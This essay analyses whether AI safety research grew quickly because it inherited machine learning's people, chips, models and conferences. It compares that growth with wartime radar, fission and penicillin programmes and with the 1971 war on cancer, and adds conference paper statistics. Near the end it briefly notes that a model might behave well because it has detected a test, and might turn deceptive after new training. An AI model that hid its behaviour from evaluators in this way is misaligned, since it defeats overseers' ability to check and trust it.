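# Whether AI safety's rapid growth was borrowed from machine learning's existing infrastructure

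## The claim and what would make it true

AI safety is the field of research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Around 2016 its researchers published a handful of papers a year. In 2025 ten leading conferences accepted well over a thousand safety papers. One explanation for this growth is that safety researchers did not have to build most of what they needed, because machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, already had trained people, computers, software and places to publish. If that is right, the growth of AI safety is a poor guide to how fast a field can grow when it has to build these things itself.

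The field has many branches, or subfields, each with its own questions and methods. Six of them matter most for the argument:

- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour.
- Alignment training covers methods for making a model behave as its developers intend, for example by having people rate its answers and training it towards the answers they prefer.
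- Adversarial robustness is work on keeping a model reliable when someone chooses inputs in order to make it fail.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of whether a model could, say, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it is to be an agent with goals, beliefs and choices.

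People in agent foundations work mostly without experiments on existing models, so they can use much less of machine learning's existing infrastructure, and the argument matters most for them.

In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. Most academics thought the subject very fringe at the time, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model a year later. In March 2020 OpenAI researchers began the series of posts that made "mechanistic interpretability" a public term, and some of them later moved to Anthropic. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, started in 2021. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the British and American governments set up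 AI safety institutes in 2023. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) finds that conference papers on safety rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 they overtook papers on AI ethics. Late that year Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Safety's share of papers at the large machine learning conferences rose again in 2026.

### Infrastructure and parent disciplines

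Infrastructure here means anything that research uses but does not have to create for itself. Machine learning had five kinds to offer: researchers who already knew how to train neural networks and study their internals; computing power from specialised chips; open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect; software for building, training and testing networks; and a publication culture of free preprints and frequent conferences, in which a result can reach readers within days.

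The five can partly substitute for one another. According to Transformer, a handful of chips could train a language model less than a decade ago, while a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) took more than 100,000 in 2025. A university group cannot afford that many, but it can download an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train, which is enough for many questions in interpretability.

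A parent discipline is an established field from which a newer one takes people, methods, standards of evidence and jobs, as well as equipment. A doctoral student who picks an interpretability topic has an adviser, a conference to submit to, reviewers who know what a proper control looks like, and a job market that will still be there if the topic goes out of fashion. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the research communities that study the internal workings of language models, shows how valuable the standards can be. It gives the example of probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal states to see what information they carry. Without careful design, many probes seemed to extract more from random states than from trained ones. Researchers in natural language processing (the part of AI concerned with human language) discovered this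 and developed better controls years before most safety researchers took up language models. Many of the newcomers then failed to read that literature, so a newer field does not necessarily use what its parent discipline offers.

Safety researchers inherited very good tools for making and measuring models, but they could not inherit a theory of what goes on inside those models, because machine learning did not have one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the quickest route to more powerful systems probably sheds little light on how those systems work.

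### Growth and maturity

A field can grow a lot without maturing much, or the reverse. Growth means more papers, people and money. Maturity means shared methods, results that build on one another, ways to train new researchers, and practical use.

Some evidence on how fields form supports keeping the two apart. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined networks of co-authors in fields from theoretical physics to nanotechnology. Early in a field's life, scattered clusters of co-authors join into one connected network, a change resembling percolation. This change looked much the same in all the fields, though their sizes and growth rates differed by orders of magnitude. So a growth rate alone is weak evidence about whether a field has come together, and even co-authors in a connected network may not agree on anything.

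Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used the word "paradigm" to describe agreement among researchers. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, applies its title to agent foundations and to AI alignment generally because researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. By that description, even the fast-growing parts of AI safety have gained more in size than in maturity. Anyone who wants agent foundations to "grow like interpretability" should say whether they want size or maturity.

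### Three strengths of the claim

The argument has no obvious founding text. Its parts come from several authors, most of whom were making some other point. The nearest ancestor is *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a July 2020 essay from the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early. Its author wanted to know how much academics in neighbouring areas were already contributing to the control of advanced AI without describing their work that way, and estimated the relevant fraction of academic AI research as

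$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and $CS$ is the part of that work that overlaps with making present systems safe. $S$ is the share that goes directly into present-day safety, and $SL$ is the part of present-day safety work that also helps in the long term. The author estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics were working on AI, so even an $SR$ of 1% would mean roughly 900 people. By comparison, only 94 people had posted on the main alignment forum since late 2018. After discounting neighbouring work by 80%, the author still thought the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the movement's own, but had little confidence in the exact figures.

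That essay discusses who contributes but doesn't explain why the field grew so quickly. One commenter came closer to the inheritance argument, saying that a well-developed field helps with any adjacent problem and deserves part of the credit for a solution. But the commenter added that this help diminishes, and that a hard problem outside the field's focus still needs people who work on it directly. Another commenter thought the 80% discount was far too small, because work done for other reasons tends to miss the core problems.

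In its weakest form, the claim is that safety research uses machine learning's infrastructure. Safety papers that use borrowed models and software and appear at machine learning conferences would support it, while a field with its own models, tools and journals would refute it. The claim is mostly true. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 94% rely on automated metrics and 38% analyse the insides of models. About 97% appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, but this figure deserves less weight because the only other venues in the sample were three ethics conferences. The count also excluded forum posts and company reports, of which there were many. Transformer describes a "parallel universe" in which safety researchers train, find funding and publish by themselves, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability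 appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Publication culture is therefore the most doubtful of the five inheritances, while the models and chips are hardly in doubt.

The middle form adds a cause: the infrastructure made AI safety grow fast, so its speed is little guide to how fast fields without that infrastructure can grow. This requires that the growth would have been absent or much slower without infrastructure built for other purposes. Supporting evidence could come from timing, if subfields tend to grow quickly soon after a usable model or tool appears. It could also come from the careers of the people who joined, or from slower growth in subfields that can use less of the infrastructure. It would count against the claim if a subfield without infrastructure grew just as fast once it had money, or if subfields with full access stayed small. There is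 a hint of the second in Silva and Oduro's counts of 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and 37 on agent foundations. The comparison is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears, because AI companies and non-profits publish many of their evaluations outside conferences, but it does suggest that access to models is not enough to produce many conference papers.

The middle form also requires that missing infrastructure be slow or expensive to replace. Even if existing infrastructure did make AI safety grow quickly, a rich donor might be able to buy a substitute for a field that has none, and then the lesson for agent foundations would not follow.

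The strongest form of the claim is that most of AI safety's apparent growth is either machine learning's own expansion or relabelling, where work that researchers would have done anyway under another name is counted as safety research. These two explanations need different evidence. If expansion explained all the growth, safety's share of machine learning papers would have stayed flat while the total rose. The total did rise; *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that output accelerated after 2015 in all five AI subfields it covered. But safety's share of accepted papers also rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025 in Silva and Oduro's count, so expansion alone cannot support the strong claim.

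Relabelling is harder to rule out. The test is whether the people writing today's safety papers were doing much the same work before the label became attractive, and whether they would have carried on without it. Saphra and Wiegreffe supply the best-documented case. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, once its practitioners turned from images to language, directly continued what language-processing researchers were already doing, and that many of those researchers later adopted the new name because it brought students, grants and attention. The labels could be arbitrary. One popular guide classed activation patching (swapping internal states between runs of a model to see what changes) as mechanistic, but credited the technique to a 2022 paper that it classed as non-mechanistic. Other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit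 newcomers with much of interpretability's recent growth, and relabelling cannot account for the many who came from outside machine learning.

Ordinary improvements in capability can also be labeled as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A higher score on such a benchmark may reflect only a more capable model. This is more relevant to what the papers achieved than to how many there were.

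The size of the relabelled part also depends on how broadly one defines safety. Silva and Oduro, who study the neglect of racial harm in safety research, deliberately used a narrow definition close to the one in AI companies' own risk frameworks, which excluded general robustness and explanation of narrow models. A broader definition would include more work that predates the label. The 2020 essay uses the broadest definition, which includes neighbouring academic work. If that work already counted as safety in 2020, the field was large then and has grown by a smaller multiple since.

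The strong form does not simply imply the middle one, and evidence for one can count against the other. If most of the growth is relabelled work, there was less rapid growth for infrastructure to cause. Both forms imply that people in agent foundations should not expect the same growth in their field, but for different reasons.

### Rival explanations

Money is one of at least four explanations for AI safety's growth that compete with infrastructure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest philanthropic funder in the area, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer (which it also funds), and governments have added institutes of their own. History does not settle how much credit funders deserve, since Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* concluded that fields vary hugely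 in how much of their growth comes from deliberate building and how much from outside conditions. If money were the main cause, growth should follow grants from subfield to subfield, whatever infrastructure each has.

Public attention after ChatGPT is another possible explanation for AI safety's recent growth, though it cannot have started that growth. The timing fits the recent increases: safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, and applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds that publications were increasing from 2016, and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

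That assumption is close to another rival explanation, that researchers finally had something to study. Someone who worried in 2012 about AI systems deceiving their makers had no system on which to test the worry. On this view, the decisive change was that such systems came to exist, and without them the field would have stayed small even with equally good tools.

The remaining explanation is commercial need. A company selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so it pays for alignment training whether or not anyone there fears catastrophe. The 2020 essay predicted that this incentive would strengthen as systems became more capable. Commercial need explains the growth of alignment training better than that of interpretability, the largest subfield in Silva and Oduro's count, which has less obvious product value. Companies also hold work back. A former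 OpenAI employee told Transformer that pre-publication review influenced which projects people were willing to start.

These explanations are hard to separate from the inheritance because the same events contributed to several of them. A capable language model is a tool for safety research, a subject of that research, a commercial product, and the reason the public started paying attention. Funding also builds infrastructure, as when a grant pays for chips, and infrastructure makes funding more effective, since a donor can hire trained people only where some exist. Suppose, as a toy model, that output is proportional to funding multiplied by the number of available researchers. Doubling either one doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. The question of what percentage of the growth "came from" funding then has no single answer. One can still ask how much smaller the field would be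 without a given factor, but the answers for different factors need not add up to 100%.

Comparing safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, helps separate the possible causes of safety's growth. About two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences, yet ethics' share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% from 2020 to 2025 while safety's rose sharply. Access to those conferences is therefore not enough to make a field's share rise. Someone who credits borrowed infrastructure could reply that ethics researchers have less use for the rest of it: about 10% of their papers study people, against 1% in safety, and only 2% look inside models, against 38%. That is a fair reply, but the large AI-risk donors also favoured safety over ethics, so funding explains the contrast about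 as well.

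## Wartime research and the science it started from

The Second World War is the best-known case of researchers building quickly on existing science. In about five years, American scientists and their allies developed microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, organised much of this work and had spent over $536 million on research by mid-1946. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) compares four OSRD programmes, on fission, radar, penicillin and malaria. The existing science that AI safety researchers started from differed in one important respect, so the field may not have grown in the same way.

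### Fission

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts how the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch finished the basic theory within weeks. Excellent physicists in good laboratories had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, because they thought they were making heavier elements. Ida Noddack had proposed the right explanation in 1934, but she had no proof and few people noticed.

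The consequences of fission were much easier to see once it had been discovered. In the previous six years, only two people had thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. After the news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week.

Ord lays out the whole route to a bomb as a chart of prerequisites. A country needed the basic concepts, major political commitment and a programme to develop the weapon, but within that programme it could choose between uranium-235 and plutonium. He rates each step by how long it took, how many national programmes failed at it and the details of the case:

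- Easy steps were ones that almost every major power could complete in under a year.
- Medium steps defeated some of the major powers or delayed them by years.
- Hard steps took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort.
- Extreme steps took many years of worldwide science, or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

Ord thinks the chain reaction was very easy to discover once fission was public. He also thinks the uranium bomb, which fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel, was easy to design compared with the rest of the programme. These ratings are one author's judgement, based on five national programmes, but they help distinguish the parts physicists already had in 1939 from those they lacked.

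The Americans lacked a way to separate isotopes on an industrial scale. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and chemists cannot extract it by ordinary means because it behaves chemically just like the rest. The Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, tried several physical methods at once and spent about 60% of its budget on separation.

No one had plutonium either, which was not yet in the periodic table. In May 1940 American physicists worked out from theory that reactors should produce an isotope of plutonium, element 94, that should work in a bomb. They did not isolate the element until early 1941. According to Ord, every country that considered a plutonium bomb had the idea before it had isolated any plutonium.

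The plutonium contained traces of another isotope that would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. The designers instead had to use implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Ord calls this exceptionally difficult and doubts that the Americans could have managed it in time without three particular experts.

The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years before the government fully committed to it in September 1942, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. About two-thirds of the total went on construction, and scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar dates the essentials of fission theory to about the summer of 1942 and describes the rest as mostly engineering and chemistry.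 Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, likewise argue that the hard scientific work was done before the project started, because the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics.

That describes the Army's project fairly, but it depends on counting from 1942. OSRD and its predecessor had been paying universities since 1940 to measure the fundamental constants of fission. The first controlled chain reaction came only in December 1942, in an experimental reactor. Gross and Sampat note that this reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. So physicists did some of the necessary science during the war, on a small budget. They could do it quickly because they already had the training and most of the theory.

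That theory was good enough for physicists to predict roughly what a bomb would do long before they could predict what it would take to make one. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice what its design required, and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons. Ord considers the estimate, made four years before anyone had built a bomb, good enough for practical planning. But the committee expected a plant for ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

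British and German researchers had good theory, but bad measurements still led them to underrate graphite as a reactor material, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found their mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce.

### Radar

Before the war, physicists and engineers understood how to send radio waves and detect their reflections, but their equipment performed too poorly at very high frequencies to be of much military use. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission brought the United States the part they lacked, the cavity magnetron, a compact device that generates powerful microwaves. The Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that November with about 20 scientists, who were testing radar sets from the roof by January. At its peak the laboratory employed about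 4,000 people, and it eventually supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

Few of these people could have been radar specialists beforehand. Bush (1945) wrote in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, his report to the President on the future of American research, that many leaders of the work had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. They applied general skill in physics and electronics to a problem outside their speciality. They are probably the closest wartime parallel to machine learning researchers who take up safety.

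OSRD funded rival methods in parallel for fission. In May 1942 it was supporting three ways of separating uranium and two ways of making plutonium. Radar researchers, by contrast, mostly worked in sequence, improving one core technology and adapting it to new uses. Gross and Sampat suggest that they could do this partly because the science behind radar was more advanced than the science behind fission.

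The reasoning goes like this. When nobody knows which method will work, trying several at once saves time and makes it likelier that at least one succeeds. Suppose each of five methods has a 40% chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

This protection is expensive because most of the money may go to methods that fail. An engineer who already has a working device and understands why it works needs it less. She can change a component, test the result and use what she learns in the next version.

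Gross and Sampat offer this only as a possibility, and four programmes are too few to settle it. The theory of fission was also well advanced by 1942, and the doubt was about which industrial process would work at full scale. Fear of a German bomb made any delay look dangerous. Step-by-step work may have been possible where researchers already had one method that worked. The magnetron gave radar researchers such a method, but nobody yet had one for making bomb material.

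### Penicillin and malaria

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould could stop bacteria from growing. A decade later, a team at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, but could not make enough to test on people. In the United States, drug companies and a government laboratory with experience of growing mould worked on producing more natural penicillin. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, when one patient needed about a million. Chemists also tried to make penicillin artificially, for which they first had to discover the molecule's structure. Some scientists promised results within months, but this work was still struggling when natural production succeeded and OSRD shut the synthetic programme down. Poor information sharing and unexpected scientific difficulties contributed to the failure. Even so, the effort that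 began with a known production method supplied penicillin during the war, and what chemists learned from the synthetic work helped them develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

The malaria programme began with less to guide it. Doctors had long treated the disease with quinine, but Japan cut off nearly all the American supply when it seized Java in 1942. OSRD supported tests of over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The Army finally relied on atabrine, which a German company had developed before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, and researchers had to find out whether these came from the drug itself or from the way American firms made it. After they established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered its use, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. The search also produced chloroquine, which came too late to help during the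 war but transformed malaria treatment afterwards.

Atabrine is an example of how existing knowledge can be worth more in an emergency than a large search for something new. The search was still worthwhile, since chloroquine proved very valuable. But researchers testing thousands of candidates cannot predict well which will work, so they can't easily promise a result by a certain date.

### What money and organisation added

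In July 1945, Bush wrote that most war research had applied existing knowledge, and that the medical advances were possible only because of a "large backlog of scientific data" from basic research before the war. He also credited government coordination and support with bringing penicillin from the laboratory to large-scale use in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken.

Bush had an interest in telling the story this way, because he was asking for permanent public funding of basic research. According to Gross and Sampat, he had even helped draft the presidential letter that requested his report. They warn that OSRD's veterans may not have been fully objective about its history, but they agree with Bush that all four programmes built on existing science.

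Selection bias is a more serious problem for Bush's argument. He backed projects only if they could help win the war, and he ranked the bomb above advanced rockets because it was more likely to be ready in time. An agency that chooses this way will mostly fund work whose science is already well developed, so its successes are little evidence of how a project with less developed science would have done.

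Only the United States finished a bomb during the war, although all five major powers attempted nuclear work and scientists had already published much of the early physics. In 1941 the British were ahead of the Americans on theory. They sent the MAUD report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Knowledge that the British had first cannot explain why only the Americans succeeded, and Ord stresses political commitment and an enormous industrial effort.

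He also stresses the importance of elite scientists. They cost little compared with factories, and money could multiply what they achieved, but no country could have acquired many more of them in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war. The United States had a large network of universities, and it gained many Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. This supports the middle form of the claim about AI safety, which requires that missing infrastructure be slow or expensive to replace.

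OSRD's officials surveyed universities for facilities, staff and current research, and preferred contractors who would need the fewest new people, buildings and machines. By October 1941 the agency's research had involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Officials could review a proposal within a week, and researchers often began work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Later the agency helped manufacturers turn prototypes into products and sent scientists to the front to show soldiers how to use radar. Its speed therefore came from both borrowing and organisation, but the wartime record does not show exactly how much each contributed.

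### The war on cancer

In 1971 the United States began a crash programme with much less science behind it. President Richard Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" against cancer, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the Act made $1.59 billion available over three years. The philanthropist Mary Lasker had campaigned for it, and a committee she founded had run newspaper advertisements telling Nixon that he could cure cancer.

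Researchers did not then know the basic biological mechanisms of cancer. They still disagreed about whether viruses or exposure to external agents caused it, according to Pierotti's *The molecular understanding of cancer* (2017). Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, compared an all-out search for a cure to trying to land on the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

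The campaign had led people to expect a cure, but none arrived. Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the programme had not moved as fast as the Manhattan Project or the moon landing. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements by people who had shaped or run the programme, he recalled answering that the bomb and the moon landing were essentially engineering efforts, and that planners knew enough of the science to schedule the work in detail. Cancer researchers, he explained, still had to understand the underlying biology before they could predict what further research they would need.

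The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The National Library of Medicine points out that the new money was not lavish and barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s, so the slow progress could reflect too little funding as well as too little knowledge. Cancer is also many diseases, and a single cure may never have been possible. But the earlier history of chemotherapy makes Upton's explanation more plausible. Congress began directing money to chemotherapy in 1954, and three years later almost half of the institute's budget went to testing thousands of compounds. The programme's first director expected that a complete cure would almost surely follow. By the 1980s scientists had found about thirty useful drugs, which helped many patients, especially children, but fell far short of that forecast.

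Defenders of the Act reply that it paid for the missing biology. Vincent DeVita, a later director, reported in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that in the 1980s his institute had about a quarter of the National Institutes of Health's budget but supported half of the country's research in molecular biology. *Mission Possible?*, the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre's retrospective for the Act's fiftieth anniversary, credits this investment with the tools behind later advances. Within ten years of the Act, scientists had found the first cancer-causing genes in human cells. Immunotherapy, which uses the patient's immune system to attack the disease, now reaches about a third of people with cancer. *The familiar dialectic between overclaiming and moral outrage over brain biology*, an article about psychiatry, describes cancer biology as a long-term effort that began to show results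 with a steep fall in deaths from 2001, thirty years after the Act.

Some of these witnesses led institutions that received the money, and some of the fall in deaths may have come from people smoking less rather than from molecular biology. Still, the reply is convincing on its main point. Funding can produce basic knowledge that a field lacks, but here it took decades, and nobody could have predicted which discoveries would result. According to the article on psychiatry, cancer researchers in the 1970s already understood something about their subject, because surgeons could give them tumours to study and they had reasonable ideas about how cell division goes wrong. A field that starts with less may need even longer.

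### Borrowed theory and borrowed equipment

Bomb designers borrowed people and laboratories from physics, along with laws that let them predict how an untried device would behave. They could decide that plutonium was worth pursuing before they had any. AI safety researchers got people and equipment from machine learning, but few such laws. They generally can't tell whether a new training method will make a model more deceptive until they train a model with it and test the result.

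Machine learning developers can forecast fairly well how a language model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power. But nobody can work out from that forecast whether the model will deceive its users, which is the kind of thing safety researchers need to know.

Much experimental safety research therefore resembles the search for malaria drugs more than the design of the bomb. People with good equipment can try many things and report many results without knowing beforehand which will be useful, which is consistent with a field that grows fast but matures slowly. Counting the 14,000 compounds would have been a good way to measure how busy the malaria programme was, but a poor way to measure how close it was to protecting soldiers.

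But machine learning itself has done very well without such a theory. In about 2019, Martin and Halina warned that a crash programme is a much riskier investment where the principles are unknown, and said that nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Companies have since spent enormous sums and built far more capable systems without settling those principles. So a missing theory does not rule out rapid progress, at least where researchers can measure success easily and often. Radar engineers could see whether a set detected an aircraft, and AI developers can see whether a program runs or a proof is correct.

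Some safety work has feedback of this sort. For example, a researcher can count how often a model agrees to a dangerous request. Deception is harder to test for, since a model may behave well because it has detected the test, and some failures might appear only in systems nobody has built yet. Theory would be most valuable in those cases, and researchers in agent foundations cannot make up for its absence with infrastructure borrowed from machine learning.

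The bomb project also had a definite goal and a single customer. Everyone at the first test in July 1945 could tell that it had succeeded. Safety researchers have no agreed test that would show that an advanced AI system is safe, and they work for companies, governments, universities and donors who want different things. Gross and Sampat point out that OSRD as a whole had a wider range of work than the Manhattan Project, its most famous offshoot, with dozens of problems and customers across the armed services and Allied governments. AI safety is closer to OSRD in this respect. But OSRD's customers were fighting the same war, and its officials could set priorities among the programmes they funded, while nobody has that authority over AI safety.

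A definite goal also changes what researchers produce. OSRD's contractors wrote over 10,000 technical reports but only about 2,500 scientific articles, and the military cared mainly about whether the devices worked. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. A count of published papers would have shown nuclear physics shrinking just as the effort behind it was growing. Counts of safety papers can likewise miss unpublished company research.

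## How much of the growth came from machine learning's own expansion

Conference records allow a comparison between safety and the rest of machine learning over the same years. A dataset from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a class combining truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

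| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The compilers finished before NeurIPS 2026, so 2025 is the last complete year. They left out workshops, preprints, company reports and forum posts. The line between safety and other research is unclear, and a model given only an abstract has to rely on the authors' description of their own work.

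The early counts are especially sensitive to classification errors. If the model wrongly labeled 0.3% of ordinary papers as safety papers, those errors would account for about 8 of the 9 safety papers counted in 2019, but only about 35 of the 744 counted in 2025.

### Conference growth and safety's share

The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers multiplied by safety's share of them. Growth from 2019 to 2025 therefore splits into two factors:

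$$\frac{744}{9} \approx 82.7 \approx 4.54 \times 18.2$$

The conferences grew about 4.5-fold and safety's share grew about 18-fold. These factors multiply, but they are easier to compare as doublings, which add. Safety papers doubled about 6.4 times, with 2.2 doublings from the growth of the conferences and 4.2 from the rise in share. By this measure, machine learning's expansion accounts for about a third of the growth and safety's rising share for about two-thirds.

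This breakdown doesn't show what caused either factor or how much the two reinforced each other. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2025 conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers. If the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size while safety's share rose as it did, they would have accepted about 164.

The split does not depend much on the starting count of nine, which is too small to be reliable. If the true count for 2019 was 18, expansion accounts for 41% of the growth, and if it was 5, for 30%. From 2022, when there were 48 safety papers, the number rose 15.5-fold, as the conferences grew 2.5-fold and safety's share of their papers grew 6.3-fold. Expansion accounts for 33% of that growth.

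Silva and Oduro's counts from ten conferences give a similar result. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, while accepted papers on all subjects rose from 6,946 to 20,160, so expansion accounts for 29% of the growth in safety papers. The two datasets are not fully independent, because both relied on DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. But Silva and Oduro also reran a sample with a model from another family, and the two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either safety or ethics.

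The expansion probably also made room for safety papers, a benefit that isn't reflected in the arithmetic. Acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30% while submissions multiplied, so the conferences could accept new safety papers without pushing out other work. In a field with a few journals and a fixed number of pages, those papers would have had to displace others.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

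Between 2023 and 2024 the conferences grew by about a third, while safety papers rose from 101 to 370. On a log scale, more than half of the rise in safety's share since 2022 came in that year.

The delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is about what one would expect, because authors submit papers months before a conference. The deadline for ICLR 2023 had already passed when ChatGPT came out, and the 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had most of a year to work on chatbots. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, covers a much wider literature. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023 itself.

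Silva and Oduro link the growth to the spread of chat models. More than half of the safety papers they examined from 2020 were about understanding models, whereas by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them.

Part of the jump may come from how researchers define safety. Silva and Oduro count a paper about fooling a language model as safety research, but one about fooling a specialised image classifier as reliability research. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would have entered the safety count without changing methods or motives. The three-conference dataset may classify such papers differently, since adversarial robustness was its largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, but it also depends on a boundary between safety and reliability.

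The growth of language-model research is another measure of machine learning's own expansion. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, or nearly tenfold. Safety papers at the three conferences grew about 41-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, keeping pace with language-model research would account for about three-fifths of safety's growth, compared with about a third for keeping pace with the conferences. This estimate is very rough because it compares the whole language-model literature with three conferences and starts from only nine safety papers. Language-model research may also have grown even faster at these conferences than elsewhere. Still, machine learning's shift toward language models probably contributed more to safety's growth than its increase in size did.

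### Who wrote the papers

The dataset's compilers also searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for the names of listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a connection to at least one of these, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could obtain.

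The 2026 figure is a lower bound, because the compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations and they count any organisation absent from their list as no connection. But correcting for the missed affiliations would raise the figure only to about 17%. The test is also generous in some ways, since thanking a funder is enough to pass it. Coefficient Giving is acknowledged in 120 papers across all years, and the next most common philanthropic funder in 10.

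The dedicated safety community grew a lot, but nearly everyone else in machine learning had more room to grow. The 2026 total was 945 papers higher than the 2019 total, and papers with no tracked connection to that community accounted for 800 of the increase.

Most of the work seems to come from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. It credits universities in its sample with 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and AI companies with 255. Companies' share of that combined total is 37%, compared with 29% for generative AI research generally. Companies also contribute to papers that others lead. Google DeepMind researchers appear as authors on 107 of the safety papers in the three-conference dataset and led 42 of them.

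Staff numbers grew much more slowly than paper counts. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) listed 70 technical safety organisations and estimated their full-time staff, mostly from their websites, at about 600 people in total. His 2022 estimate, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, was about 300. By these estimates, staff doubled in three years while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold.

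If McAleese's researchers had written all those papers, their output would have risen from about 0.16 papers per person in 2022 to 1.24 in 2025. They are unlikely to have become eight times as productive, so either other people wrote most of the additional papers, or the same people had previously published their work somewhere else.

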